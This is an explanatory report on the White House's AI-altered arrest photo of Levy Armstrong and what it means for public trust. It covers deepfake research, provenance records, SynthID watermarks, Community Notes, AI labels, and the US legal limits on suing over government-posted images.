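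Gillian Murphy, who led a study of false memories from deepfake videos, said her findings didn't indicate a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with existing kinds of misinformation, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. Perhaps the White House could have persuaded as many people with a caption claiming that Levy Armstrong had wept, though that post would have been less humiliating and less popular.

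### Trust in the government

Spikes told Huamani that the government has a responsibility to provide accurate information and that sharing fake content erodes the trust people should have in the government, though he added that he was "always kind of skeptical of the term trust." He thought that this also worsens existing distrust of news organizations and universities.

An altered image tends to mislead some viewers and make others distrustful. People who believe the tears were real have no reason to trust the White House less, but people who learn about the edit do. Exposing the edit quickly therefore reduces false belief but increases distrust. Some of that distrust is reasonable, because people who stopped taking White House photographs at face value in January had learned that those photographs could be altered. The harm Spikes describes begins when people also stop believing accurate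 official information, or start to doubt sources that have done nothing wrong.

In 2020 the political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an experiment on whether fakes produce that wider doubt. They used a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, and tested it on 2,005 people in Britain. Some participants saw the full video, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. Others saw short clips that left this out. The clips didn't make people more likely to believe that Obama had said the words, but they left more people unsure, and people who were unsure had less trust in news on social media.

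Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment is the one most often cited for the idea that fakes damage trust even when they fool few people. Its evidence that feeling unsure about a video lowers trust in news is weaker than its evidence that the video made people unsure. Vaccari and Chadwick could assign people at random to a clip but couldn't assign them to feel unsure, so people who already distrusted the news may have been quicker to doubt the video.

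More recent experiments found that doubt spread from fake material to real material, mainly as a side effect of warnings. Clark and Lewandowsky found in their second experiment that the general warning made people less sure of Carter's guilt even when his confession was real, though it didn't make them more likely to think a video was fake. They recommend against using such general warnings. Spearing and colleagues found that people who had read a warning about the deepfake also put less trust in the voiceover that introduced the witness.

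Other evidence suggests that people still trust pictures. In most of the detection tests, participants erred by accepting fakes, and Kramer and colleagues measured a clear bias toward answering "real photo," even though participants knew that the set included fakes. If years of AI images had made people generally cynical, they would probably have rejected real photographs instead. But those tests are from 2025 or earlier, and a bias in an online experiment may not carry over to political pictures from a government that the viewer dislikes.

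All of these studies measured trust in images, in news or in a particular story. None used a government as the source of the fake or measured trust in a government afterward. An official account might make a fake more believable at first and more damaging to trust once exposed, or people's opinions of the Trump White House might already be so firm that one more picture changes hardly anything.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could show some people the arrest post under the White House's name and others the same post from an unknown account, tell half of each group that the photo was altered, and then ask everyone whether they believe a genuine government photograph on another subject. Ordinary polls about trust in government are a poor substitute because many other things affected public opinion in 2026.

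Srinivasan's point about permission concerns people who post rather than viewers. He said that official AI content invites ordinary people to post similar things and gives policymakers and others in positions of credibility permission to share such content without labels. Later events fit his prediction. Brooke Rollins, a cabinet secretary, posted her "SNAP fraudster" costume nine months later, and most of the AI-made campaign videos researchers tracked that fall had no disclosure.

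But the tools also became better and cheaper over those months, and campaigns would probably have used them whatever the White House did. Social networks also give campaigns a motive. Srinivasan himself said that platforms tend to "algorithmically privilege" extreme and conspiratorial content. Examples of people defending their own fakes by pointing to the White House's would be much stronger evidence for his view.

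### The liar's dividend

When people know that fakes are common, a politician caught doing something embarrassing can call the real evidence fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of this tactic the *liar's dividend*. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether the benefit exists.

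Participants learned about real scandals involving four American politicians, most by reading a text report and the others by watching a video. The researchers then compared how people felt about the politician after he apologized, stayed silent, or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. Some of the false claims suggested that nobody can know what is true anymore. Others accused opponents of spreading lies, which encourages supporters to rally around him.

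Both kinds of false claim raised support for the politician among supporters of both parties, and they worked better than silence or an apology. Schiff and colleagues found this benefit for text reports, but the claims were largely ineffective against video. The claims also didn't reduce people's general trust in the media. In another experiment, a fact check eliminated the politician's gain.

Williamson describes the finding about video more mildly in a policy brief on the research, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, calling the strategy "less successful" there. Either way, the result may be out of date. Schiff and colleagues finished the first version of their paper by 2023, when few people had seen convincing AI video. Voters in 2026 have much better reason to think a video might be fake.

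Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that falsely calling a real video fake can make people discount it. When a notice falsely identified the real bribe video as a deepfake, the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. The smaller drop for the meat-eating video, from 83% to 79%, could easily be due to chance. One difference between the two sets of experiments is that the notice on Carter's video appeared to come from a social media platform, while in the other set the claim came from the politician caught on camera, who had an obvious reason to lie.

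Schiff and colleagues didn't separately test photographs, which fall between text and video. A photograph is better evidence than a written report but is now very easy to fake, so it is unclear how much a politician would gain today by calling a real one AI-generated.

The White House's altered posts could make it easier for others to dismiss real images as fake, because they remind everyone how realistic such edits have become. They could also hurt the White House, because its critics can now dismiss its genuine photographs. In January, a spokesperson gave NOTUS an assurance about other detainees' pictures that would have been more credible a week earlier.

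### The pictures of Trump and Natalie Harp

On Monday 14 September 2026, images appeared online that seemed to show Trump kissing his assistant, Natalie Harp, on a golf course. They spread to millions of people within days, and the White House had to persuade people that they were fake. The Washington Post story *REVEALED* (Nover and Waldvogel, 2026) quotes its response: "This is clearly a fake photo."

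There were two versions of the image, one sharp and one blurry, and in the sharp one the woman's hand had six fingers. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a fact-checker at the BBC, found that OpenAI's detector identified the sharp version as a product of the company's tools. Neither OpenAI's detector nor Google's flagged the blurry version at first, but he later found a copy of it that Google's did flag. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Dartmouth College, thought that the sharp version probably came first and that someone had blurred it to remove the watermark. Sardarizadeh couldn't establish which came first or who had made them.

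The White House then blamed Democrats for the pictures, with much less evidence. Keith Edwards, a popular left-wing influencer, had used the sharp version as the cover image of a YouTube video, but he said his team had found it online. The widely shared copy came from an X user named Mykhailo Rohoza, who said he had also found the picture online and had used ChatGPT to brighten a blurry version. Nobody has identified who made the picture. Politicians also blamed their opponents in one of the two strategies that Schiff and colleagues tested, though in this case the claim that the picture was fake was true.

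Rohoza told the Post that he had posted the picture as a joke and hadn't expected more than 10 million views. His explanation resembles the meme defense, but officials treated his picture as a claim about what had happened, not as a meme, and said it was false. Reporters had wanted them to treat the picture of Levy Armstrong the same way.

How much should such a denial count? A denial is informative only if the White House would be more likely to issue it when a picture is fake than when it is real. Suppose that a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the Harp picture is fake, and that the White House would deny a fake 95% of the time. If the viewer also thinks officials would deny a real picture 40% of the time, then hearing the denial should raise the 50% to about 70%. If the viewer thinks they would deny a real one 90% of the time, the denial raises it only to 51%, and the White House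 might as well have said nothing. (The percentages are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any others.)

The important number in this example is how often officials would deny something true. The arrest photo isn't direct evidence of that, because officials dodged questions about the edit but never denied it. The post shows only that the White House will publish a fake, not that it will lie about one when asked.

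Many viewers won't draw that distinction, and the White House has given them little reason to. It called the Harp picture fake when the picture embarrassed the president, but a few days later it didn't comment on Trump's altered picture of Xi Jinping's arrival. An office that says whether a picture is real mainly when the answer helps it will have trouble being believed, even if all its answers are accurate.

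Many of Trump's real posts are so odd that invented ones also seem plausible. *People Are Generating a Flood of Fake News About Trump* (Novak, 2026) describes X users who make one of his AI images a little stranger and share it as something he posted. In July 2026, one such fake showed Trump with Mahatma Gandhi, John F. Kennedy and Jesus. Trump had actually posted a picture of himself with Kennedy that week. People could once reject a fake presidential post because no president would publish such a thing, but that test no longer works with Trump. Novak doubts that these fakes hurt Trump's reputation, but they make it harder to keep an accurate record of what the president has said.

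Farid saw the spread of the Harp pictures as part of a gradual loss of trust in images. "When you sow distrust of the visual record, nothing has to be real," he told the Post. The pictures are weak evidence for so broad a claim, because people online corrected them quickly and viewers could count the fingers themselves instead of relying on the White House's word. The denial would matter far more if the picture were a careful edit of a real photograph of Trump, the hands looked normal, and the original wasn't public. Fact-checkers might then have little to go on except an uncertain detector score and a statement from the office that posted the altered picture of Levy Armstrong.

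## Whether labels, provenance records and user notes can help

When the White House called the Harp pictures fake, viewers had to decide how far to trust it. Provenance records and watermarks give people evidence that doesn't depend on trusting whoever posted a picture. Labels and Community Notes notify people who would never think to check.

### A signed history of the file

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organizations founded in 2021. Companies usually call the records "Content Credentials" when they show them to users. If everyone who handled the arrest photo had used the standard, its history would have gone roughly like this:

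1. **Camera.** The phone calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It adds a few statements, such as the time and the fact that a camera took the picture, and signs everything with a secret key.
2. **Blur.** Someone opens the file in an editing program and blurs the agent's face. The program writes a second record with an entry for the edit and a new hash, keeps the camera's record inside it, and signs the result.
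3. **Tears.** An AI editor changes Levy Armstrong's face and adds a third record, which names the AI company and marks the picture as partly made by AI.
4. **Lettering.** Another program puts "ARRESTED" across the picture and adds a fourth record.
5. **Platform.** X checks the signatures against a list of trusted signers, recalculates the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file since the last signature, and offers viewers the history.

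The standard also lets a program store a small copy of each earlier version. A viewer who opened the history might therefore have seen Levy Armstrong's calm face next to the crying one, the comparison that exposed the edit in January.

In practice this chain can break at every step. Few phones signed their pictures in January 2026, and many editing programs drop the record or leave one that no longer matches the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists other ways to lose it, including uploads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots. X normally removes most of the hidden data from pictures that people upload. So even a perfect history of the arrest photo would probably have disappeared at the last step. (Twitter had helped Adobe and The New York Times start an earlier provenance project in 2019, three years before Musk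 bought the company.)

Anyone who wants to hide an edit can remove the provenance record. A missing record isn't suspicious, because most genuine photographs don't have one either.

A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is true. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera in multiple-exposure mode could sign a picture it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked the camera certificates it had issued.

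Provenance records are more useful for proving that a photograph is real than for detecting a fake. Signed camera files would have let reporters check the White House's assurance to NOTUS about the other detainees' pictures.

### How far the standard has spread

Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, told Huamani in January 2026 that widespread use of provenance records could be a step toward a solution. But he didn't expect extensive adoption of the C2PA system for at least another year.

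Ten months later, his forecast looks about right. Companies that make AI tools have moved fastest. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024, and in May 2026 it said its products met the coalition's conformance requirements, so other companies' software can recognize its records as trustworthy.

Cameras and platforms are further behind. According to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, its Pixel 10 was the first smartphone to sign pictures in its built-in camera app. In May, Google extended this to video on three generations of Pixel phones and added a check for Content Credentials to Gemini. It also said Meta would start labeling signed camera pictures on Instagram. These are advances, but most people don't own a Pixel, and none of this helps someone looking at a picture on X.

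### How a hidden watermark works

A watermark survives some of the treatment that destroys a provenance record, because the signal is in the pixels. The best-documented one is Google's SynthID, which Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain in detail. It uses two neural networks:

- The *encoder* takes a finished picture and changes many pixels very slightly, in a pattern too faint for people to notice.
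- The *decoder* looks at any picture and gives a score for how likely it is to contain such a pattern.

Google trained the two networks together. In each round the encoder marks a picture, and the training program damages it at random, for example by cropping or compressing it. The decoder then has to tell damaged marked pictures from damaged unmarked ones. In the paper's notation, training looks for the encoder *f* and decoder *g* that minimize the average of

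ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here *x* is the original picture, τ is the random damage, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The right answer is +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one. The condition at the end keeps the mark invisible by limiting *d*, a measure of how different the marked and unmarked pictures look, to a maximum of ε, which the designers set. A larger ε would make the mark easier to read after damage but also easier to see.

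The mark can also carry a short message, such as which company's model made the picture. A longer message is harder to hide and to recover, so designers have to trade off invisibility, durability and message length.

Somebody must then decide how high a score counts as a detection. When Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with rival systems, they set each one to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures by mistake. At that rate, checking a million unmarked pictures would produce 1,000 false alarms, which is why they argue for very low error rates.

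SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures, so it can mark the output of any generator, which made it easy for Google to share. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026, and by then Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos.

Fact-checkers have had some success with SynthID watermarks. In July 2026 Snopes found one in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). When new pictures of Trump kissing a woman on a golf course spread in late November, one popular detector, which guesses from the look of an image, rated them "93% real." Novak (2026) reports in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* that SynthID's detector found OpenAI's watermark in them, and that the watermark survived editing in Photoshop. But the watermark isn't indestructible, and in September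 the detectors at first missed the blurry version of the earlier Harp picture.

### Checking the arrest photo again

In January 2026 the public could look for SynthID only by asking Gemini. Kohli and Richardson (2025) had announced that check two months earlier in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Gemini gave The Intercept three incompatible answers about the arrest photo. In July, Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini could still confuse SynthID results within a single chat.

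On 7 October Google opened a separate website for the check, so people no longer need to rely on a chatbot's account of the result. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the site can read marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

Anyone can now upload the White House's picture there. A positive result would be strong evidence for Gemini's first answer, which pointed to Google's AI. A negative result would mean much less, because OpenAI didn't use SynthID until four months after the arrest, and xAI, whose Grok also produced a near copy for The New York Times, isn't among the companies Simons lists. Someone could also have used a program that adds no mark.

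### The restored column

A picture that Trump posted in October to show off restoration work at the White House illustrates how useful a positive result from a detection tool is. It compared an old column with the restored one, and Google's tool flagged the restored version as "made or edited with OpenAI," according to gen-ai.news, which summarizes a 15 October report in The Verge.

"Made or edited" covers everything from inventing a whole picture to removing a speck of dust. OpenAI's help page is similarly broad, describing a positive result from the company's own checker as a sign that one of its tools "likely processed" the file. So the flag alone doesn't show that anything in the picture was false. For example, someone could have photographed the finished column and asked ChatGPT to brighten the picture.

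The picture itself provided better evidence. Reddit users noticed that the restored column had a different number of steps on each side, and that neither number matched the "before" photograph. The two pictures also had nearly the same camera angle and fine detail, which would be surprising for photographs taken months apart. Together with the flag, these clues suggest that somebody asked an AI tool to turn the "before" picture into an "after" picture. The restoration may still have taken place, but the picture is poor evidence of it.

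A few weeks later, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, had the opposite problem. He posted a photo over Thanksgiving weekend, and people called it fake because it carried the SynthID mark. Khanna explained that he had used AI to hide family pictures in the shot, but Novak reports that many people still didn't believe the photo was real.

The arrest photo could easily have raised the same difficulty. If somebody had used an AI tool to blur the agent's face in Noem's version, a detector could have flagged both that true picture and the White House's false one as AI-edited. Readers could tell the two edits apart from a provenance record if the software described each of them, but usually not from a watermark.

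### How X chooses a Community Note

A Community Note is the only one of these remedies known to have been applied to the arrest photo in January. X looks for notes that raters with different views agree are helpful, because a simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear.

To do this, a program tries to explain every rating with a formula that X has published:

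predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first term, μ, is the average rating across the whole system. The second, *i*ᵤ, is how generously this rater tends to score notes. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the effect of shared viewpoint, which is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after the program has allowed for viewpoint. The program estimates these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. In the basic version, X shows a note when *i*ₙ reaches about 0.40.

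Suppose that two people had written notes on the arrest photo, with ratings from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), and that μ is 0.3. The first note calls the picture fascist propaganda. Critics of the administration rate it 0.8 and supporters rate it 0. The program attributes most of that to viewpoint and gives the note an *i*ₙ of only 0.1, so X doesn't show it. The second note points out that the picture is altered and links to the original. Both groups rate it 0.75, its *i*ₙ is 0.45, and it appears. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out differences between generous and strict raters.)

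The real note, which said plainly that the image was "digitally altered," was of the second kind. Even the administration's supporters could check that claim by looking at Noem's post, which may be why the note succeeded. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes volunteers had proposed on X had never been shown.

### Whether the note came in time

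User notes reduce sharing once they appear. In 2025 Isaac Slaughter, Axel Peytavin, Johan Ugander and Martin Saveski published a study of about 40,000 posts on which people had proposed notes. They used similar posts to estimate how each post would have spread without a note. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% and views by 14%, but over a post's whole life the note cut reposts by only 12% and views by about 6%.

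The two figures for reposts differ because most reposts happened before the note appeared. If a note removes 46% of later reposts but only 12% of all reposts, only about a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note.

The arrest photo probably followed the same pattern. It had millions of views on the first afternoon. News reports don't include the time the note appeared, but a researcher could find it in the data X publishes about its notes. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post before a note appeared, so some early viewers may have learned of the correction, but people who only saw the picture got no notification.

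Experienced volunteers on X can write a note about an image instead of a single post, and X then tries to show the note wherever the same image appears on the site. That would help when people saved the crying picture and posted it again on X, but not with copies on Facebook or in private messages.

### What X's rules require

X also has rules against misleading media. In the version it published in 2023, X could label or remove a deceptively altered picture if it was likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion about a public issue. The rules exempted memes and satire, but only if they didn't cause significant confusion about whether the media was authentic. Under that wording, calling the arrest photo a meme would not have been enough to exempt it, because X would still have had to decide how much it confused people.

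In March 2020, X, then called Twitter, applied an earlier rule and put its first "manipulated media" label on an edited video of Joe Biden posted by Dan Scavino, Trump's White House social media director. Reports on the arrest photo mention the Community Note but no label from X, although the edit was much easier to prove than most.

X has since begun to apply AI labels automatically. On 12 August 2026, it labelled a post in which Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, announced her departure. The label, "Made with AI," appeared within minutes and was gone by nightfall, according to IBTimes UK's *Karoline Leavitt Resigns* (2026). The episode shows that X's system doesn't exempt senior officials. It also shows that such a label explains little, since readers couldn't tell what AI was supposed to have done to the post.

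X is working on that problem. In November its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples of labels that describe how someone used AI in a post and why X's system flagged it (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). For the arrest photo, a label specifying that AI had changed the woman's face would be more useful than "Made with AI."

Meta has gone further and will stop recommending realistic AI-made images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram if the person posting them doesn't disclose the AI, though users can appeal if the system makes a mistake (Puri (2026), *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations*). The penalty gives anyone who wants a large audience a reason to disclose their use of AI. It would do less to restrain the White House, which already has millions of followers and can count on opponents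 to spread its pictures.

### What a label should tell people

David Rand, who questioned the word "meme" in January, had worked on AI labels for years before the arrest photo. In *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2024), he, Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein and Adam Berinsky distinguished between using a label to tell viewers how a picture was made and using it to warn them that the picture may mislead.

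These two kinds of label often conflict. Khanna's photo would need only the first, while the arrest photo needed the second and would have needed it just as much if someone had painted the tears by hand.

A label's wording matters too. In 2023 Epstein, Rand and others asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which kinds of content various terms applied to. People associated "AI generated" with how content was made, whether or not it was misleading, while they associated "manipulated" and "deepfake" more with misleading content, whether or not it involved AI. By that standard, the volunteers' note calling the arrest photo "digitally altered" was better worded than X's automatic "Made with AI" label would have been.

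AI labels made people less inclined to believe and share social media posts when Wittenberg, Epstein, Rand and others later tested several of them with thousands of Americans. But in two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that the label "AI-generated" made people trust news headlines less even when the headlines were true. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. So an AI label would have given only a weak warning about the arrest photo, and the same label would unfairly reduce trust in many harmless pictures.

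### Pictures without a label

Labeling only some fakes can also make the unlabeled ones more believable. If people expect platforms to label fakes, they may assume an unlabeled picture is real. Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and Rand tested this with news headlines in a 2020 study and named it the *implied truth effect*.

In one of their experiments, participants who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of the false headlines. Others saw warnings on some of the false headlines. They were willing to share only 16% of those, but the warnings also made them more willing to share the false headlines that had none, at 36%.

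The effect went away when the researchers also marked some of the accurate headlines as "true", because a missing label could then mean that nobody had checked. Signed camera photographs could serve the same purpose as those "true" marks. If Instagram labels some images as camera originals and others as AI-made, viewers have less reason to assume that unlabeled images are genuine. But the study used headlines, and people may rely on missing labels more or less when they look at photographs.

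Labeling is riskiest with a source like the White House. If it labeled its obviously fake images but left a realistic edit unmarked, the labels would make the edit more convincing.

### The federal plan for official pictures

The federal government once planned to label its own content. Section 4.5 of President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 set out three stages. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to authenticate real content and to label and detect AI-made content, then another 180 days to develop guidance on those methods. Within 180 days after that, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, was to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content they published. The stated purpose was to strengthen public confidence in official digital content.

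Only the first stage produced a public result. In November 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, published *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*. It surveyed watermarks, provenance records and detectors and found that none of them solves the problem alone. The order's deadlines add up to 600 days, so the instructions to agencies were due around June 2025. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the instructions never appeared.

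The order might not have covered the arrest photo. It used a legal definition of "agency" that includes the Executive Office of the President, but the Supreme Court has read similar words in the Freedom of Information Act to exclude the president's closest staff. The Department of Homeland Security would have been covered even if the White House's X account had been exempt. An authenticated original on Noem's account would have been even easier to compare with the White House's version.

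Neither of the Trump administration's two main AI policy documents of 2025 replaced the order's plan with a similar one. In an April memo, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write their own policies on generative AI but set no general rule on labeling pictures. The administration's AI Action Plan, released in July, discussed deepfakes as a danger to the courts and recommended technical standards to help judges and lawyers deal with fake evidence. The National Security Agency and its British, Canadian and Australian counterparts gave more general advice in January 2025, when they recommended Content Credentials, but nobody has to follow it.

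The White House could still label its pictures voluntarily. Viewers would have learned more from the words "edited image" in the post than they could from a watermark, and the words would have been there from the first view.

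## What the law allows the White House to post

No federal law requires the White House to label an altered photograph, and Levy Armstrong would have great difficulty suing over one. If a newspaper had published the picture, she could have asked a court to decide whether it was libel. When the federal government is the publisher, immunities and exceptions block nearly every claim before a judge considers whether the picture was a joke.

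### Government speech

Government speech is what a government says on its own behalf, and the Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment doesn't require that speech to be neutral. A health department can pay for advertisements against smoking without also paying for advertisements that promote it. By the same reasoning, nobody can use the First Amendment to make the White House post Levy Armstrong's account of her arrest, or to stop it from mocking only left-wing protesters.

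This doctrine protects officials only against complaints that their speech is one-sided. They still may not use their power to punish people for speaking. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group because of its views on guns.

Levy Armstrong could argue that the White House post was a punishment for protesting. Courts ask whether an official's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking. If the action is only words or pictures, they usually look for a threat, and a humiliating picture probably isn't enough. The arrest would deter people far more, but under *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) a claim of retaliatory arrest usually fails if the officers had probable cause.

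### Would the picture be libel?

Libel is a false statement of fact, in writing or a picture, that damages someone's reputation. Because Levy Armstrong is prominent in the dispute, she would probably also have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This is normally the hardest part of a libel case, but it might be the easiest part of hers because whoever had the tears added knew she hadn't shed them. She would still have to find out who that was and whether the person who posted the picture also knew.

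Damage to reputation is harder to show, because most people don't think less of someone for crying in handcuffs. Levy Armstrong could argue that composure matters to a trial lawyer and protest leader, or that some viewers would take the tears as a sign of guilt. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about invented quotations, the Supreme Court held that deliberately altering someone's words isn't enough for libel unless it materially changes their meaning. A judge could similarly ask whether altering her face materially changed the photo's meaning.

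The caption may be easier to challenge in court than the added tears. Minnesota's riot statute requires force or violence, or a threat of it, and prosecutors never charged the woman in the photo with riot. But the White House could reply that "church riots" was heated language for a real disturbance, and courts are lenient about such language. "Far-left agitator" is almost certainly opinion.

A court would consider the meme defense under *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler had printed a mock liquor advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. A jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact, so it wasn't libel, but still awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court threw out the award, holding that a public figure can't recover for distress caused by a publication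 like this one without showing that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

The arrest photo fails the parody test that Hustler passed, because the picture was plausible and had no notice saying it was altered or a joke. Hustler's advertisement was absurd, and small print at the bottom told readers not to take it seriously. A judge applying *Hustler* would look at what a reasonable viewer could understand from the picture, so it would matter little that Dorr called it a meme three hours later.

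A *false light* claim fits the picture better than libel. It covers publicity that gives a false impression of someone in a highly offensive way, even if their reputation doesn't suffer. But the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to recognize false light in *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998), partly because it feared the effect on free speech. Washington, D.C., recognizes the claim, and Levy Armstrong's lawyers could argue that the White House acted there.

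### Why a lawsuit would probably end early

Even a strong libel claim would run into two federal laws. Nobody can sue the United States for damages without its consent. Congress gave that consent for many injuries caused by federal employees in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but it excluded claims "arising out of" libel and slander. The Westfall Act of 1988 then protects the employees themselves. If Levy Armstrong sued Dorr, the case would probably go like this:

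1. The attorney general, whose department is prosecuting her, certifies that Dorr was acting within the scope of his job.
2. The United States takes his place as the defendant.
3. The government's lawyers point out that the Tort Claims Act doesn't allow libel suits against the United States.
4. The judge dismisses the case without deciding whether the picture was false or harmful.

In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a federal employee stays protected even when substituting the United States as the defendant leaves the injured person with nobody to sue. Calling a defamation claim "false light" probably wouldn't help, because courts look at the substance of the complaint.

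She could challenge the certification in the first step, but courts define the scope of a job broadly. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a congressman was doing his job when he told a reporter, while explaining why he and his wife had separated, that a Muslim civil rights group raised money for Hezbollah. Publishing messages on the White House account is much more clearly part of a communications official's job.

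The Westfall Act doesn't cover claims that an official violated the Constitution. But in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow damages suits against federal officers for First Amendment retaliation. A president also has absolute immunity from damages for official acts.

### The shoplifting flyer

The closest Supreme Court case about an official picture is *Paul v. Davis* (1976). Shortly before Christmas in 1972, two Louisville-area police chiefs gave about 800 merchants a flyer with the names and photographs of people they called "active shoplifters." One was Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer whom police had arrested for shoplifting the year before. No court had convicted him, and a judge dismissed the charge soon after the flyer went out. Davis kept his job, but his supervisor warned him not to get into similar trouble again.

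Davis argued that the police had taken away his good name without due process. The Court rejected the claim, 5 to 3, because the Constitution does not protect reputation alone as "liberty" or "property". Under the resulting rule, which lower courts call *stigma plus*, a plaintiff must have lost a legal right or status as well as reputation.

Levy Armstrong had already lost her liberty through her arrest that morning when the White House posted the picture, so the post did not cause that loss. The alteration probably makes no legal difference either. Davis lost his case even though the flyer falsely called him an active criminal, which was more damaging than the change to Levy Armstrong's photo.

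Part of the reasoning that denies Levy Armstrong a constitutional remedy fits her case badly. Justice Rehnquist wrote for the majority that Davis might still sue for defamation under state law, and he didn't want the Constitution to replace that body of law. The Westfall Act, passed twelve years later, bars that state claim against federal employees.

### Rules against prejudicing a trial

A Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR 50.2, limits what the department's employees may publicize about a criminal case before trial. They may give the defendant's name, age and job, the charge, and the circumstances of the arrest. They should state only "incontrovertible, factual matters" and add no opinions about the defendant. They also should not release photographs of a defendant unless this serves a law enforcement purpose, such as finding a fugitive.

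The arrest photo is close to a textbook example of what the regulation discourages, but the regulation applies only to "personnel of the Department of Justice." That excludes White House staff and Noem, who ran a different department, so her accurate photograph was also outside the rule. Bondi was the official it most clearly covered. A defendant can't sue to enforce the regulation.

Professional conduct rules also limit what lawyers can say about their cases. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer working on a case may not make public statements that are substantially likely to materially prejudice it. Prosecutors must also avoid comments likely to increase public condemnation of the accused, and take reasonable care to stop people "assisting or associated with" them from making statements the prosecutors couldn't make themselves.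 Federal prosecutors have to follow the rules of the state where they work.

So the rules could apply to the White House only indirectly, if its communications staff counted as associated with the prosecutors, which the government would surely deny. In September 2025 Judge Margaret Garnett, who was overseeing the federal murder case against Luigi Mangione, warned that two Justice Department officials seemed to have broken the local court's version of these rules in posts on X. Prosecutors replied that the two weren't part of the team on the case. The government could make that argument more easily about Dorr, who works at the White House rather than the Justice Department.

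If the case goes to trial, the judge can ask possible jurors whether they saw the picture and excuse anyone it influenced. She can also move or delay the trial. These steps protect the verdict more than Levy Armstrong's dignity, and they depend on jurors knowing what influenced them.

### Limits on propaganda spending

For decades, Congress's spending laws have barred agencies from using money for "publicity or propaganda purposes" that Congress hasn't authorized. Congress has never defined the phrase. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, applies it to covert propaganda, material that inflates an agency's importance, and purely partisan material.

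The arrest photo probably isn't covert propaganda, self-praise or purely partisan material. Propaganda is covert when the audience can't tell that the government made it, as with prepackaged television reports that the Bush administration sent to local stations in 2004. The arrest photo had the White House's name on it. It also didn't mainly praise the White House. The auditors treat material as purely partisan only if it has no connection with official business, and an arrest is official business.

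None of the three categories depends on whether the material is true. In 2004, the auditors found notable omissions and other weaknesses in Medicare advertisements but still judged the spending legal. The Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' partisan activity, fits even less well, because Levy Armstrong wasn't running for office and the post didn't mention a party or an election.

### Deepfake laws and bills

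States have passed many laws against deepfakes, mostly about sex or elections, and Minnesota has both kinds. Its election law covers images realistic enough that a reasonable viewer would believe they show something the subject really did. The image of Levy Armstrong with false tears might well meet that definition. But the law applies only close to an election, and only if the person sharing the image wants to hurt a candidate or influence the result. Levy Armstrong wasn't a candidate. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers only intimate images.

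A broader state law would face two obstacles. One is that the First Amendment protects much false speech by private people. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it restricted too much protected speech, including satire, and X has sued to overturn Minnesota's. The other obstacle is that under the Constitution, states can't regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress agrees, so a state could require companies to label altered images but not the White House.

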